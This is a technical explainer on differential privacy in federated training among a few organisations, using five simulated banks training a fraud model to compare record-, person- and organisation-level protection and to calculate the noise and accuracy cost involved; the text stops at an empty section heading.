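# Differential privacy in federated training among a few organisations: when the accuracy cost is acceptable

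## Federated training and the noise that differential privacy adds

Federated training lets several data holders train one machine-learning model while each keeps its data on its own computers. They exchange only updates, which are changes to the model's parameters. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a computation can reveal about one protected person, record or organisation. Engineers usually meet that limit by adding random noise during training, which makes the model less accurate.

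Suppose five banks want to train a shared model that flags fraudulent payments. Each bank has seen only some kinds of fraud, and the law or caution stops them from pooling their customers' transactions. Roth, Tickoo and colleagues (2026) simulated this case with staff from J.P. Morgan, the Bank of New York and the Royal Bank of Canada in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE*. They gave each of five synthetic banks 200,000 payment records, about 0.5 to 0.6% of them fraudulent. Google Cloud and the payments network Swift developed a real federated system against fraud in cross-border payments, according to the review *Federated Learning Architecture* (2026). But after interviewing 21 people who work on federated training between organisations, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) concluded in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo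 Federated Learning in Practice* that adoption remains limited.

Banks that go ahead with federated training have to decide whether to add noise, and how much, based on what they want to hide and how much of the benefit of joining is left with the noise added.

### One round of federated averaging

The standard procedure is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. A central server, called the aggregator, runs it in rounds. For the five banks, a round goes as follows.

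1. The aggregator sends every bank the current parameters w.
2. Each bank starts from w and trains on its own records. It takes a small batch, computes the gradient (the direction in which the model's error rises fastest), moves the parameters a short step the opposite way, and repeats this for one or more passes over its data.
3. Bank k sends back its update Δₖ, the difference between the parameters it ended with and w.
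4. The aggregator averages the updates, weighting bank k by its share nₖ/n of all the records, and adds the average to w.

In the fraud simulation, the five banks held equal amounts of data, so each had a weight of one fifth. They trained a small neural network in batches of 64 records, with one pass over the data per round. The scores levelled off within three to five rounds.

The common starting point in step 2 matters. When McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models from different random parameters and averaged them, the averaged model performed badly. When they started both models from the same parameters, the averaged model did better on the full training set than either model alone.

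Google first developed the procedure for phones, and federations of phones differ greatly from federations of organisations such as banks. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) puts typical phone federations at a million to ten billion devices, of which the server picks 50 to 5,000 for each round. A given phone will probably take part only once, and 5% or more of those picked drop out. Federations of organisations have 2 to 100 members, which are almost always online and can join every round. Much of the theory of private federated training relies on picking a few participants at random from a very large pool, which is impossible with only five banks.

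Liu, Hu and colleagues (2022) state in *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* that federated training by itself gives participants' data no formal privacy guarantee. The data stays at home, but each update is computed from it and can reveal it directly. In a simple model with one parameter per word, for example, the nonzero entries of a user's gradient show exactly which words the user typed. The finished model also depends on everyone's data, and all five banks, which are competitors, receive a copy. A later section covers the separate, empirical question of how much an attacker can recover in practice.

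### What differential privacy promises

Let M be the randomised training procedure, D a dataset, and D′ the same dataset with one protected unit added or removed. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The inequality means that any model the training produces would have been nearly as likely without that unit's data. The privacy budget, ε, sets how close the two probabilities must be, and a smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. The unit can be one payment, one customer or one whole bank, and the guarantee differs greatly between them even though the inequality has the same form.

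With ε = 1 (and δ = 0), adding or removing one unit can make any outcome at most e ≈ 2.7 times as likely. An observer who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular payment was in the training data can become at most 73% confident that it was. With ε = 10 the factor is 22,026, so the formal guarantee barely limits the same observer, who could in principle reach 99.995%.

A common target is ε = 10. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a practical guide from Google, calls ε ≤ 1 strong and ε ≤ 10 reasonable. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) repeats these tiers for synthetic data and calls the guarantee above 10 "vacuous" on its own. The 2023 guide's tiers assume that the protected unit is a person, or that each person contributes at most one record, so a bank with thousands of payments per customer cannot use them to call ε = 10 per payment reasonable.

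Ponomareva and colleagues give two reasons for tolerating an ε of 10. First, the definition of differential privacy guards against an attacker who knows the entire dataset except for one unit, and real attackers know less. Second, the standard calculation assumes that the attacker sees every intermediate state of the model, though usually only the final model is released. The second reason is weaker in federated training among organisations, because each one receives the shared model after every round.

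The δ is a small slack that allows the ε bound to fail. In the worst case, each of n units is exposed with probability δ, so the expected number exposed is nδ, and the convention is to keep δ well below 1/n. For a bank with 200,000 records, that means well below 5 × 10⁻⁶. Roth and colleagues' sample code sets δ to 10⁻⁵, which is looser than the convention. The practical harm is probably small, because when the stated ε fails under Gaussian noise, a somewhat larger ε still holds, rather than a record suddenly being published.

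Values of ε are not always directly comparable between papers, because some define neighbouring datasets by replacing one unit with another, whereas the definition above adds or removes a unit. A replacement combines a removal and an addition, so the same ε gives a guarantee roughly twice as strong under the replacement definition. Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) have since written official *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* for the US standards institute NIST.

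### Clipping, noise and two algorithms

Noise can hide a contribution only if there is a ceiling on the contribution's size, and gradients have no natural ceiling. Clipping imposes one. For a chosen length C, it replaces a vector v by

v · min(1, C/‖v‖),

which leaves short vectors alone and shrinks long ones to length C. Adding or removing one clipped vector now changes a sum by at most C. The Gaussian mechanism then adds to every coordinate of the sum a random number from a normal distribution with standard deviation zC, where z is the noise multiplier.

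For a single release with ε below 1, the classical formula is z = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, z ≈ 10.6, so the noise in each coordinate is over ten times the largest contribution one unit can make. The sum stays useful only if it combines a great many contributions.

The noise scales with C, so the privacy guarantee depends on z and not on C. C still affects accuracy, because a low ceiling cuts off real signal and a high one adds more noise than is needed to mask most contributions.

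Two algorithms apply this recipe, and they differ in what they clip.

DP-SGD protects single records. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) presented it as a change to ordinary gradient descent. At each step the program draws a random batch of records, computes a separate gradient for each one, clips each gradient to length C, sums them, adds the noise, divides by the batch size and takes a step. In a federation each bank can run this on its own machines, as the simulated banks did, and send out only the resulting update. Later computation on the noisy gradients cannot weaken the privacy guarantee, so the guarantee also covers the update, the average and the final model. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) warns that the results are highly sensitive to the clipping length, the noise multiplier, the learning rate and the batch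 size.

DP-FedAvg protects everything a participant holds. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, built it for phone keyboards. The participants train locally without noise. Each then clips its whole update to length C, and the aggregator adds noise to the combined updates. Geyer, Klein and Nabi (2017), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning*, arrived at nearly the same method independently. With m participants in a round, their rule for the new model is

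w_new = w + (1/m) · (sum of clipped updates + noise of standard deviation zC).

They set C to the median length of the round's updates, and acknowledge that computing this median without noise is strictly a privacy violation. Dividing by m shrinks the noise along with everything else, but this helps much less with five banks than with thousands of phones.

### Adding up the cost over many rounds

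Each round reuses the same data and so reveals a little more about it. Under the simplest rule, basic composition, the privacy budgets add up, so twenty rounds at ε = 0.5 give a total of ε = 10. This bound is valid but looser than necessary, because it assumes the worst-case noise in every round.

A privacy accountant is a program that tracks the privacy loss over a training run more tightly. The loss is the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability with the protected unit and its probability without it, and it is random because the noise is random. Abadi and colleagues' moments accountant bounds the moments of the loss's distribution, adds them up across steps, and converts the total into a pair (ε, δ) at the end. For 10,000 steps with z = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 1% of the records in each batch, it gives ε ≈ 1.26, compared with 9.34 from the best earlier theorem. The lower figure comes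 entirely from a better proof, since the training run and its noise are the same in both cases.

Newer accountants track the whole distribution of the privacy loss, which lowers the computed ε somewhat further. In an example from Ponomareva and colleagues with a million records, batches of 5,000 and z = 1, the newer method lowers ε from 1.2 to 0.59 for one pass over the data, and from 4.95 to 4.62 for 100 passes. In practice, people choose ε, δ and the length of training, and the software finds the z that fits.

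These figures are low because of random sampling. If each record enters a batch only with probability q, most steps don't use a given record and can reveal nothing about it. As long as an observer does not know which steps used the record, a step whose privacy loss would be ε without sampling has a loss of roughly q(e^ε − 1), or about qε when ε is small. For a batch of 64 out of 200,000 records, q is 0.00032, and a loss of 0.5 per step falls to about 0.0002. *Lap2* (2026), a paper on a variant of DP-SGD, names this amplification of privacy as the method's main strength.

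Sampling whole participants has the same effect. In their paper on language models McMahan and colleagues computed upper bounds on ε at z = 1 for federations of various sizes:

| Participants | Sampled per round | ε after 1 round | ε after 1,000 rounds | ε after 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 1.73 | 3.06 | 187 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1.17 | 1.28 | 8.13 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

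When each round samples from a billion phones, extra rounds add almost no privacy loss. When five banks all join every round, the sampling rate q is 1, so sampling does not amplify privacy for the bank as a unit. Liu and colleagues make this point about organisations generally. The payment records inside each bank can still benefit from amplification, because the bank can sample as small a fraction of its own records as it likes.

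However, the proofs usually assume that each record enters each batch independently at random, while most training software shuffles the data once and works through it in order. Ponomareva and colleagues report that many papers shuffle the data but state the ε for random sampling, a habit they trace to the experiments of Abadi and colleagues. Shuffling also amplifies privacy, but the amplification proven so far is smaller. A bank that receives a privacy figure from a vendor should ask whether the software sampled at random or shuffled.

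### What the accuracy cost is measured against

The accuracy cost is the difference in performance between a model trained with noise and one trained without it. Three models could serve as the one without noise, and the fraud simulation includes all three. It scores each model by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of frauds caught and runs from 0 to 1.

- The non-private federated model scored 0.903 after 20 rounds and 0.920 after 100. The gap between it and the noisy model is the price of the noise alone.
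- The pooled-data model, trained on all the records in one place, scored 0.925. It shows what the banks give up by keeping their data apart, which here is very little.
- The local-only model, which each bank trains on its own records, averaged 0.643. A bank that stays out has this one.

For the decision to join, the local-only model matters most. A convenient measure is the share of the gain kept: the private federated score minus the local-only score, divided by the non-private federated score minus the local-only score. At ε = 10 per record the simulated banks scored 0.879 after 100 rounds, so they kept 0.236 out of 0.277, or 85%. (The local-only figure comes from the 20-round experiment, so the match is not exact.)

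That gain is probably larger than most real organisations would see. Roth and colleagues generated the frauds by rule and gave no bank training examples of every type, so a bank training alone was bound to miss some. Real organisations often have enough data to train a decent model of their own. On a dataset of passing vehicles, Liu and colleagues found that local training could beat federated averaging even when neither used noise.

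Their experiment also shows that a comparison with local-only training should state whether the local model includes noise. When they added noise to both methods at the same ε, federated averaging could outperform local-only training, because averaging cancels part of the noise that each participant adds. That comparison suits an organisation that would have to protect its local model anyway, for instance because it gives the model to customers. A bank that would keep its own model in-house doesn't need to add noise to it, and should compare the noisy shared model with a noise-free local one.

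## Choosing what to hide: a record, a person or a whole organisation

The five banks have to choose the protected unit before they choose ε, because the unit determines whether having only five members is a problem. For record-level protection, the number of banks matters little, because noise can hide a single payment among 199,999 others at the same bank. The small membership becomes a problem when the unit is a whole bank, because there are only four others to hide it among.

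### What each unit hides and what stays visible

Under record-level protection, the two datasets in the definition differ by one row, such as a payment or a scan. Someone who inspects the model cannot tell with confidence whether that row was in the training data or what it contained. Patterns across many rows, such as a company's fraud rate and customer mix, stay visible. Suppose one of the simulated banks counted about 1,000 frauds in 200,000 payments and published the count with random noise of standard deviation 1.4. With the right type of noise, this satisfies record-level protection at ε = 1, yet it reveals the fraud rate to within about a thousandth of a percentage point. Banks in federated training don't publish such counts, but their updates depend on their share of frauds, and record-level noise is far too small to guarantee that the share stays hidden.

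Under person-level protection, the two datasets being compared differ by everything held about one person, at every organisation. This also hides habits, such as a customer's weekly payment to a clinic, which record-level noise can fail to hide because they appear in dozens of rows. The bank's overall figures stay visible, since one customer among thousands hardly changes them.

Organisation-level protection compares datasets that differ by one bank's entire data. With a small ε, an observer can learn little about that bank's fraud rate or customers, or even whether it took part, beyond what the other four banks' data would have taught the model anyway. But if only one bank has seen a certain kind of fraud, a strong organisation-level guarantee also stops the others from reliably learning about it from that bank, and learning about unfamiliar frauds was the main reason to join. Record-level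 protection still allows this learning when the fraud appears in hundreds of rows, because together they can shape the model without any single row mattering much.

### The case against hiding whole organisations

Organisation-level protection comes from work on phones, where hiding everything on one device hides one person. Liu and colleagues argue that it suits hospitals, banks and schools badly, as do Lowy and Razaviyayn (2021) in *Private Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server*. A hospital's dataset describes thousands of patients, and privacy laws typically concern the patients, not the hospital. Both papers therefore recommend record-level protection inside each organisation. In Lowy and Razaviyayn's version, everything a hospital sends out during training must satisfy differential privacy with respect to its own records, whatever the other hospitals do, so patients have to trust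 only their own hospital.

Lowy and Razaviyayn also object that organisation-level protection lets data leak to the aggregator and the other organisations. The usual design does have this problem, but the cause is that the aggregator adds the noise, not that the protected unit is an organisation. A bank could instead clip its whole update and add noise before sending it, though this would reduce accuracy further.

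Liu and colleagues add that the law may require organisations to disclose that they take part, in which case participation cannot be hidden. Their evidence for this is thin, because they cite only a study that used federated training on hospital records to predict deaths from COVID-19. Disclosure would also remove only part of the protection. Competitors who know that a bank took part would still learn little about its fraud rate if ε is small, because replacing the bank's data with a different dataset only roughly doubles the effective ε.

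Their stronger argument is that organisations in different jurisdictions may need different privacy budgets (ε), while organisation-level protection usually sets one for everyone. Interviewees told Kuo and colleagues that differing state laws make collaboration within the United States difficult, and one described another country's privacy law as "very fragmented". With record-level protection, each bank picks its own ε and adds its own noise, and a lax choice by one bank doesn't weaken the guarantee for records held at another. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-silo Federated Learning with Record-level Personalized Differential Privacy*, go further and let each person choose a budget for their record. A record with a smaller budget enters the training batches less often, so it loses less privacy. On two real datasets, this gave a more accurate model than methods that ignored these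 differences in preference.

The last argument is about loss of accuracy. Protecting a whole organisation also protects every record in it, but with few organisations it takes so much noise that Liu and colleagues consider it too strict for most purposes. Strengthening record-level protection until it covers the organisation does not avoid this loss. Lowy and Razaviyayn point out that a small enough record-level ε implies protection of the whole dataset, which can be practical for a phone with a few records. But a bank with 200,000 records would need a record-level ε of 0.00005 to reach an organisation-level ε of 10.

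### When the company's own figures are the secret

These arguments cover only the people in the data, but competing companies also have secrets to protect. One researcher told Kuo and colleagues about building a fraud detection prototype with fraud rates typical of the industry, "because we wouldn't even get these from the company we're working with". A company that keeps its fraud rate from its own research partner is unlikely to want rival banks to infer it from a model. Intellectual property was also a major concern in the interviews wherever data gives a company a competitive advantage. Record-level and person-level protection do not hide company-wide figures such as fraud rates at any practical ε.

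Some theoretical work already aims to protect a figure of this kind. *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning* (2025) bounds what an observer of summed updates can learn about each organisation's "sensitive-class concentration", the share of its data that falls in a sensitive category. The paper's notation includes a separate term for what the other organisations' data already reveal about that share. For example, if five banks in one region have similar fraud rates, four of them can estimate the fifth's rate from their own, however much noise the fifth adds.

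The interviews show that companies guard their figures, but they don't show that companies would give up accuracy to hide them with differential privacy. All of Kuo and colleagues' interviewees worked under legal contracts, and one platform operator said its collaborations did not require privacy-enhancing technologies. A company that worries about one statistic may also have a less drastic remedy than hiding its whole dataset. For example, a bank could discard legitimate payments until frauds make up a share that all five banks have agreed on. Its updates would then reveal much less about its true fraud rate, though without any formal guarantee.

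Liu and colleagues are right about the default. When the duty is to protect customers or patients, organisation-level protection reduces accuracy to hide information that nobody asked to keep secret. But it is the only one of the three units that directly covers an organisation's own figures, which competitors may want to keep from each other.

### People with many rows or several banks

Record-level protection fully protects a person only if that person has a single row. Liu and colleagues assume that each person does, giving the example of students who each attend one school, and leave other cases to future work. Liu, Lou and colleagues make the same assumption. The assumption fails for payments, because a customer who uses a card every day produces more than 30 rows in about a month.

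The guarantee for several rows, called group privacy, follows from applying the definition repeatedly. If deleting one row changes a probability by a factor of at most e^ε, deleting k rows changes it by a factor of at most e^(kε). When δ is above zero, it also grows, to k·e^((k−1)ε)·δ. For a person with ten rows, a record-level guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ becomes ε = 10 and δ ≈ 0.08, and a δ that large would be unacceptable by any convention.

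Kato, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uldp-FL*, calculated how fast the guarantee deteriorates in a typical run of DP-SGD, with 100,000 steps, z = 5 and a 1% chance for each record to enter a batch. They held δ at 10⁻⁵ throughout:

| Rows per person | ε for the person |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.85 |
| 32 | 2,100 |
| 64 | 11,400 |

Multiplying 2.85 by 32 gives only 91. The rest of the increase comes from holding δ fixed and from slack in the conversion. The real privacy loss may therefore be well below 2,100, but even 91 is far too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee.

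Having accounts at several banks weakens a person's guarantee further. Each payment is recorded at one bank and gets that bank's ε, so no single record has a worse guarantee than the largest ε any bank chose. A person's ε, however, is the sum over all their records at every bank. Someone with one record at each of three banks, which use ε = 1, 2 and 3, has a total of 6. With 20 records at each bank, the total is 120, even with δ = 0.

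Organisation-level protection doesn't solve this either. One person can influence all five banks' updates, so noise that hides a single bank's update is five times too small to hide that person at the same ε.

### Limiting what one person can contribute

Kato and colleagues' method, ULDP-FL, limits each person's total contribution directly, whatever the number of rows or organisations. It requires the organisations to have matched their records beforehand, so that the same customer has the same identifier everywhere. In each round:

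1. Each bank takes one customer at a time, starts from the shared model and trains on that customer's rows only.
2. The bank clips the resulting update to length C and multiplies it by a weight. Each customer's weights add up to 1 across all the banks.
3. The bank adds up its customers' updates and adds its share of the noise.
4. The aggregator combines the banks' totals using secure aggregation, a kind of cryptography that shows it only the sum.

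A customer with 90 payments at one bank and 10 at another might have weights of 0.9 and 0.1. That customer's contribution is then at most 0.9C + 0.1C = C, the same as for someone with a single payment. The noise has to hide one customer among all customers, so the small number of banks no longer matters much.

The simplest choice is to weight every bank equally, at 0.2 each for five banks. But a customer of only one bank then contributes at most 0.2C, while the noise stays the same size. Weighting each bank by its share of the customer's rows avoids this, but it requires knowing how many rows each customer has at every bank, which the banks may not want to disclose. Kato and colleagues designed an encrypted protocol that applies these weights without revealing the counts. Its running time was practical for two medical models with fewer than 100 parameters. The running time grows in proportion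 to the number of parameters, and Kato and colleagues leave models with millions of parameters to future work.

They tested ULDP-FL on card fraud, handwritten digits and two medical datasets, with four to six organisations in the main experiments, z = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵. They compared it with two simpler ways of protecting a person. The first clips each organisation's whole update and adds enough noise to cover a person with records in every organisation. Its ε was small, but its accuracy was much lower. The second caps the number of rows per person, runs ordinary DP-SGD and converts the result by group privacy. It was reasonably accurate, but its ε was usually very large. ULDP-FL was nearly as accurate as the second and kept ε small, though it was less accurate and converged more slowly than training without noise. The proportional weights sped up convergence, and in the fraud data they helped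 most when rows were unevenly spread over many organisations.

The simpler approach did better in some cases. With 1,000 cardholders and about 25 rows each, capping rows per person at the median or the maximum gave higher accuracy than ULDP-FL, but at a much larger ε. With 10,000 people and about six images of digits each, capping rows at two per person gave a reasonably small ε. Kato and colleagues conclude that group privacy may be the better choice when the dataset is large and people have only one or two rows each.

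Kato and colleagues created artificial people for these experiments by assigning rows to them at random, whereas a real customer's payments resemble each other. They came closest to this in a test where each person held images of at most two different digits. With 100 people, ULDP-FL converged noticeably worse in that test, because training on one person's rows at a time exaggerates the differences between people. The problem was smaller with 10,000 people, which is encouraging for banks, but the experiments did not include real customers with accounts at several banks.

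### How many organisations it takes to identify someone

Adding up a person's budgets gives a worst-case limit, but it doesn't show when an attacker could pick that person out. Liu and Li (2026) studied this in a simple model in *Cross-Silo De-Anonymization Under Local Differential Privacy*. Each of n people has a random yes-or-no attribute at each of k organisations. Every organisation publishes its attribute for the same unknown target, after flipping it with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), a method called randomised response. The attacker knows everyone's true attributes and looks for the person whose attributes best match the published answers.

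The attack changes from hopeless to nearly certain around a threshold of

k* ≈ 8 ln(n)/ε²

organisations, for small ε. In simulations with up to 2,000 people, the attacker succeeded half the time at about 1.5 times the threshold. For a population of a million and ε = 1, k* is about 110. Gaussian noise with δ = 10⁻⁵ raises it roughly 24-fold, by Liu and Li's calculation.

The threshold is more informative about networks of a hundred hospitals that each publish one statistic than about a handful of banks training a model. If five banks each gave one yes-or-no answer, the answers could separate a population into only 32 groups, even with no noise. But a bank in federated training sends thousands of numbers in every round, and at a loose ε these can carry much more about a person than one answer does. The analysis also allows each person only one row per organisation. Liu and Li proved that the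 attacker fails below the threshold for any kind of noise, but their proof that the attack succeeds above it covers only randomised response, and their experiments used synthetic data.

One of their results does apply to small groups. In their example, neither of two organisations' releases reveals anything about a person's attribute, but the two together do, because the attribute depends on whether the underlying records agree. An organisation that checks only its own output would miss this leak. For networks above the threshold, they also proved that organisations using randomised response at a fixed ε cannot prevent identification if each adds its noise independently. They sketch a remedy in which organisations jointly count how many of them have released something about a person and add more noise once the count gets high. The shared weights in ULDP-FL are a more developed form of coordination,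 since they cap a person's contribution across the whole group.

### Comparing ε values that protect different units

People often compare two values of ε without checking what each one protects. Suppose one vendor offers the banks ε = 1 per record and another offers ε = 8 per person. For a customer with 50 payment records, the second guarantee is much stronger despite its larger ε, because the first amounts to ε = 50 at best for that customer. Neither offer meaningfully protects a bank that wants to hide its fraud rate.

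The term "user-level" has several meanings. Lowy and Razaviyayn use it for an organisation's whole dataset, and Kato and colleagues use it for one person's rows across all organisations. The longer version of Kato and colleagues' paper, *ULDP-FL* (2023), lists ten variants of differential privacy in federated training, including another "user-level" definition for phones that each have their own privacy budget. A bank should therefore ask a vendor what the two neighbouring datasets differ by, and whether that difference extends across organisations.

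The table matches common aims to units.

| Aim | Unit | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Hide one scan or payment when each person has a single row | Record | Whether anyone appears twice, at one organisation or several |
| Protect customers or patients with many rows or several providers | Person | Whether the organisations can match people across their datasets |
| Let organisations under different laws set their own ε | Record, or person within one organisation | How many people appear at several organisations, since their budgets add up |
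| Keep a company's fraud rate or customer mix from competitors | Organisation | Whether enough organisations take part to keep the model useful |
| Hide that a company took part | Organisation | Whether its participation is already public |

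## Calculating the noise needed to hide a whole organisation

If the five banks want to keep their fraud rates from each other, they need organisation-level protection, which requires enough noise to hide any one bank among the five. A short calculation gives the amount of noise and shows why the same method works far better for phones.

### Why fewer organisations means more noise

In DP-FedAvg, the aggregator adds noise to the sum of the K updates, each clipped to length C, and divides by K. If one bank sent an update of zero instead of its real one, the sum would move by at most C. That holds for five banks and for five thousand, so the noise on the sum needs the same standard deviation, zC per coordinate, in both cases. Dividing by K leaves noise on the average of

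zC/K.

If the banks' updates are similar, their sum is about K times as long as one update, so dividing by K leaves a signal about as long as one update, while the noise shrinks by a factor of K. For the same z, the average for a group of 5 therefore has 2,000 times as much noise as the average for a group of 10,000, and no more signal. *Client-Level Differential Privacy via Adaptive Intermediary in Federated Medical Imaging* (Jiang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same formula, with 6 or 20 hospitals as the participants.

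The formula holds when all organisations have equal weight, but ordinary federated averaging weights them by their number of records. A bank with half of all the records could therefore move the average by C/2. The noise would then have to be zC/2, as if only two banks took part.

It also assumes that the guarantee compares a bank's real update with a zero update. Ponomareva and colleagues consider this "zero-out" version practically equivalent to adding or removing a unit. But when everyone knows which five banks take part, the banks may care more about whether a competitor could tell their data from an entirely different dataset. Swapping the data can turn an update of length C into one that points the opposite way, which moves the sum by 2C. *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning* uses 2C for this reason. Getting this stronger guarantee at the same ε doubles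 the noise figures below. Noise also increases if the banks don't trust the aggregator and each adds the full zC to its own update. The noise in the average is then zC/√K, which is 2.2 times as much for five banks.

The banks would not benefit from imitating phone federations and drawing two of the five at random in each round. *Subsampling is not Magic* (Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela, 2024) shows why. If each participant joins a round with probability q, the noise on the sum can shrink roughly in proportion to q at the same ε. But the sum then contains only about qK updates, so the aggregator divides by qK instead of K, and the two effects cancel. Räisä and colleagues proved this for the limit of many rounds and found that, with fewer rounds, sampling leaves more noise than full participation. Sampling also leaves out some updates, which makes each average less representative. They studied the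 sampling of records in DP-SGD, but the mathematics is the same when the unit is a bank. Phone federations have little noise because their pool is so large, and sampling mainly spares them from contacting every phone in every round.

### A worked example with five banks

Suppose the banks train for T = 15 rounds and set δ to 0.00001. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, give a convenient way to add up the privacy loss, using a single number ρ. If one unit can change a result by at most Δ and the noise has standard deviation σ, then ρ = Δ²/(2σ²). With Δ = C and σ = zC, each round costs 1/(2z²). The costs add up over the rounds, so

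ρ = T/(2z²).

Under Gaussian noise, the privacy loss follows a normal distribution with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. The chance that it exceeds ρ + λ is at most e^(−λ²/4ρ). Setting that chance equal to δ and solving for λ gives

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

For ε = 8, ρ can be at most 1.05, which requires z ≈ 2.7. For ε = 1, ρ can be at most 0.021, which requires z ≈ 19. The conversion from ρ to ε is "fairly tight, but not completely optimal", according to *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022). An exact calculation for Gaussian noise lowers z to about 2.3 and 14 respectively, which improves the results below by at most a quarter.

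Differentially private training adds noise to every parameter. In a model with d = 10,000 parameters, which is small for a neural network, the noise vector is about √d = 100 times as long as the noise in one coordinate. The average of the clipped updates can be no longer than the clipping length C, and the ratio of the noise vector's length to C is z√d/K.

| Organisations (K) | Ratio at ε = 8 | Ratio at ε = 1 |
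|---|---|---|
| 5 | 53 | 380 |
| 20 | 13 | 95 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 19 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.2 |

With five banks and ε = 8, the noise is 53 times as long as the longest average update that clipping allows. For the two to be equally long, the group would need about 270 organisations at ε = 8 and about 1,900 at ε = 1. The ratio grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model with a million parameters would make every ratio ten times as large. The experiments in *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy* trained a final layer of 66 parameters on top of a frozen network. At that size, the ratio for five banks at ε = 8 would be 4.3.

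Since the ratio falls with K, Jiang and colleagues propose raising K by splitting each hospital into v sub-clients, each of which sends its own clipped update. They state that this reduces the noise without harming privacy, but the guarantee stays the same only for a single sub-client. A whole hospital now sends v updates and can move the sum by vC, so the same noise hides it less well. Bun and Steinke proved that ρ grows with the square of the group's size. In the example above, if every hospital were split into four, ε = 8 for each quarter would mean an ε of about 45 for the whole hospital.

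### How much of the noise cancels out

A ratio of 53 is a reason for concern, but it doesn't predict the model's accuracy, partly because the noise spreads over 10,000 directions and only a small part of it lies along the direction in which the banks' data would move the model. Along that direction, the noise on the average has a standard deviation of zC/K, which is 0.53C for five banks at ε = 8, while the signal can be as large as C. The harm from the rest of the noise depends on how strongly the model's predictions react to changes in the other 9,999 directions, which differs between models.

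Noise also partly averages out over the rounds. If the updates keep pointing the same way, 15 rounds move the model by up to 15C along the useful direction. The noise in that direction is random each round, so it grows only by a factor of √15 ≈ 3.9, to 2.1C. At ε = 1, the noise reaches 14.7C, about equal to the largest possible signal.

Training for more rounds doesn't improve this further, because keeping ε the same requires z to grow with √T, which exactly offsets the gain from averaging. Taking all directions together, the accumulated noise is √(d/(2ρ))/K times the largest possible accumulated signal, whatever the number of rounds. For five banks, this ratio is about 14 at ε = 8 and 98 at ε = 1.

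These figures are also optimistic, because they assume that every update has the full length C and that all the banks' updates point in the same direction. The average of five unrelated updates of length C has a length of only about 0.45C. Banks that have seen different kinds of fraud have the most to learn from each other, but their updates may well be closer to unrelated than to aligned.

Bun and Steinke proved a firmer limit on the total information that the output of such a training run can carry about the data of all K organisations together. It is at most ρK² nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. For five banks at ε = 1, the limit is three quarters of a bit over all 15 rounds, or 1.3 bits with the exact value of z, which is about enough to answer one yes-or-no question. Almost all of the resulting model's ability therefore comes from its starting parameters rather than the banks' data.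 At ε = 8 the limit is about 38 bits, enough in principle to pick the best of 200 billion candidate models, so the calculation does not rule out useful learning. For 100 organisations at ε = 1, the limit is 300 bits.

### The smallest group that any algorithm can protect

A cleverer algorithm might do better than clipping and adding Gaussian noise. Bun and Steinke note that some (ε, δ)-private methods avoid their information limit by using the slack in δ. In *Tight and Robust Private Mean Estimation with Few Users* (2022), Esfandiari, Mirrokni and Narayanan proved a limit that applies to every (ε, δ)-private algorithm for estimating a mean, which is what an aggregator does with the updates in each round. The number of participants must be at least of the order of ln(1/δ)/ε, even if each has unlimited data.

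The proof uses group privacy. Suppose an algorithm's answer lies within some fixed distance of the true mean with probability at least 2/3. The distance can be arbitrarily large.

1. Start with arbitrary data at all n banks. The true mean could lie anywhere on an endless line, which has room for any number of non-overlapping target zones. The algorithm can't give all of them a substantial probability, so for some zone the probability p₀ that its answer lands there is practically zero.
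2. Replace the first bank's data with copies of the value at the centre of that zone. Differential privacy allows the probability of landing in the zone to rise to at most e^ε·p₀ + δ.
3. Do the same with the second bank, the third and so on. Each replacement multiplies the probability by at most e^ε and adds at most δ.
4. After n replacements, every bank's data sits at the centre of the zone, so the algorithm must land there with probability at least 2/3.

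With p₀ = 0, the probability after n replacements is at most

δ(1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((n−1)ε)) = δ(e^(nε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, this reaches only 0.35 with 11 banks and passes 2/3 with 12. Five banks reach 0.0009, so an algorithm that protects them at ε = 1 finds the right zone less than once in a thousand attempts, even when all five hold identical data. Solving for ε instead gives the strongest protection that is compatible with a useful answer:

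| Organisations | Smallest possible ε |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.09 |

The table uses the full chain of inequalities from Esfandiari and colleagues' proof, which gives a stronger result than the lemma they state. They simplified the final step, so their lemma rules out only n ≤ ln(1/δ)/(3ε), which is 3.8 participants at ε = 1. They define neighbouring datasets by replacement, but the argument also works for adding and removing, in which case it starts with no banks and adds them one at a time.

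The limit has this form because, as Bun and Steinke point out, group privacy remains meaningful only up to a group size of roughly ln(1/δ)/ε, which is about 11.5 at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. If the whole federation is smaller than this, the guarantee hides everything its members know in common, including what they hoped to learn together.

### When the possible answers are limited

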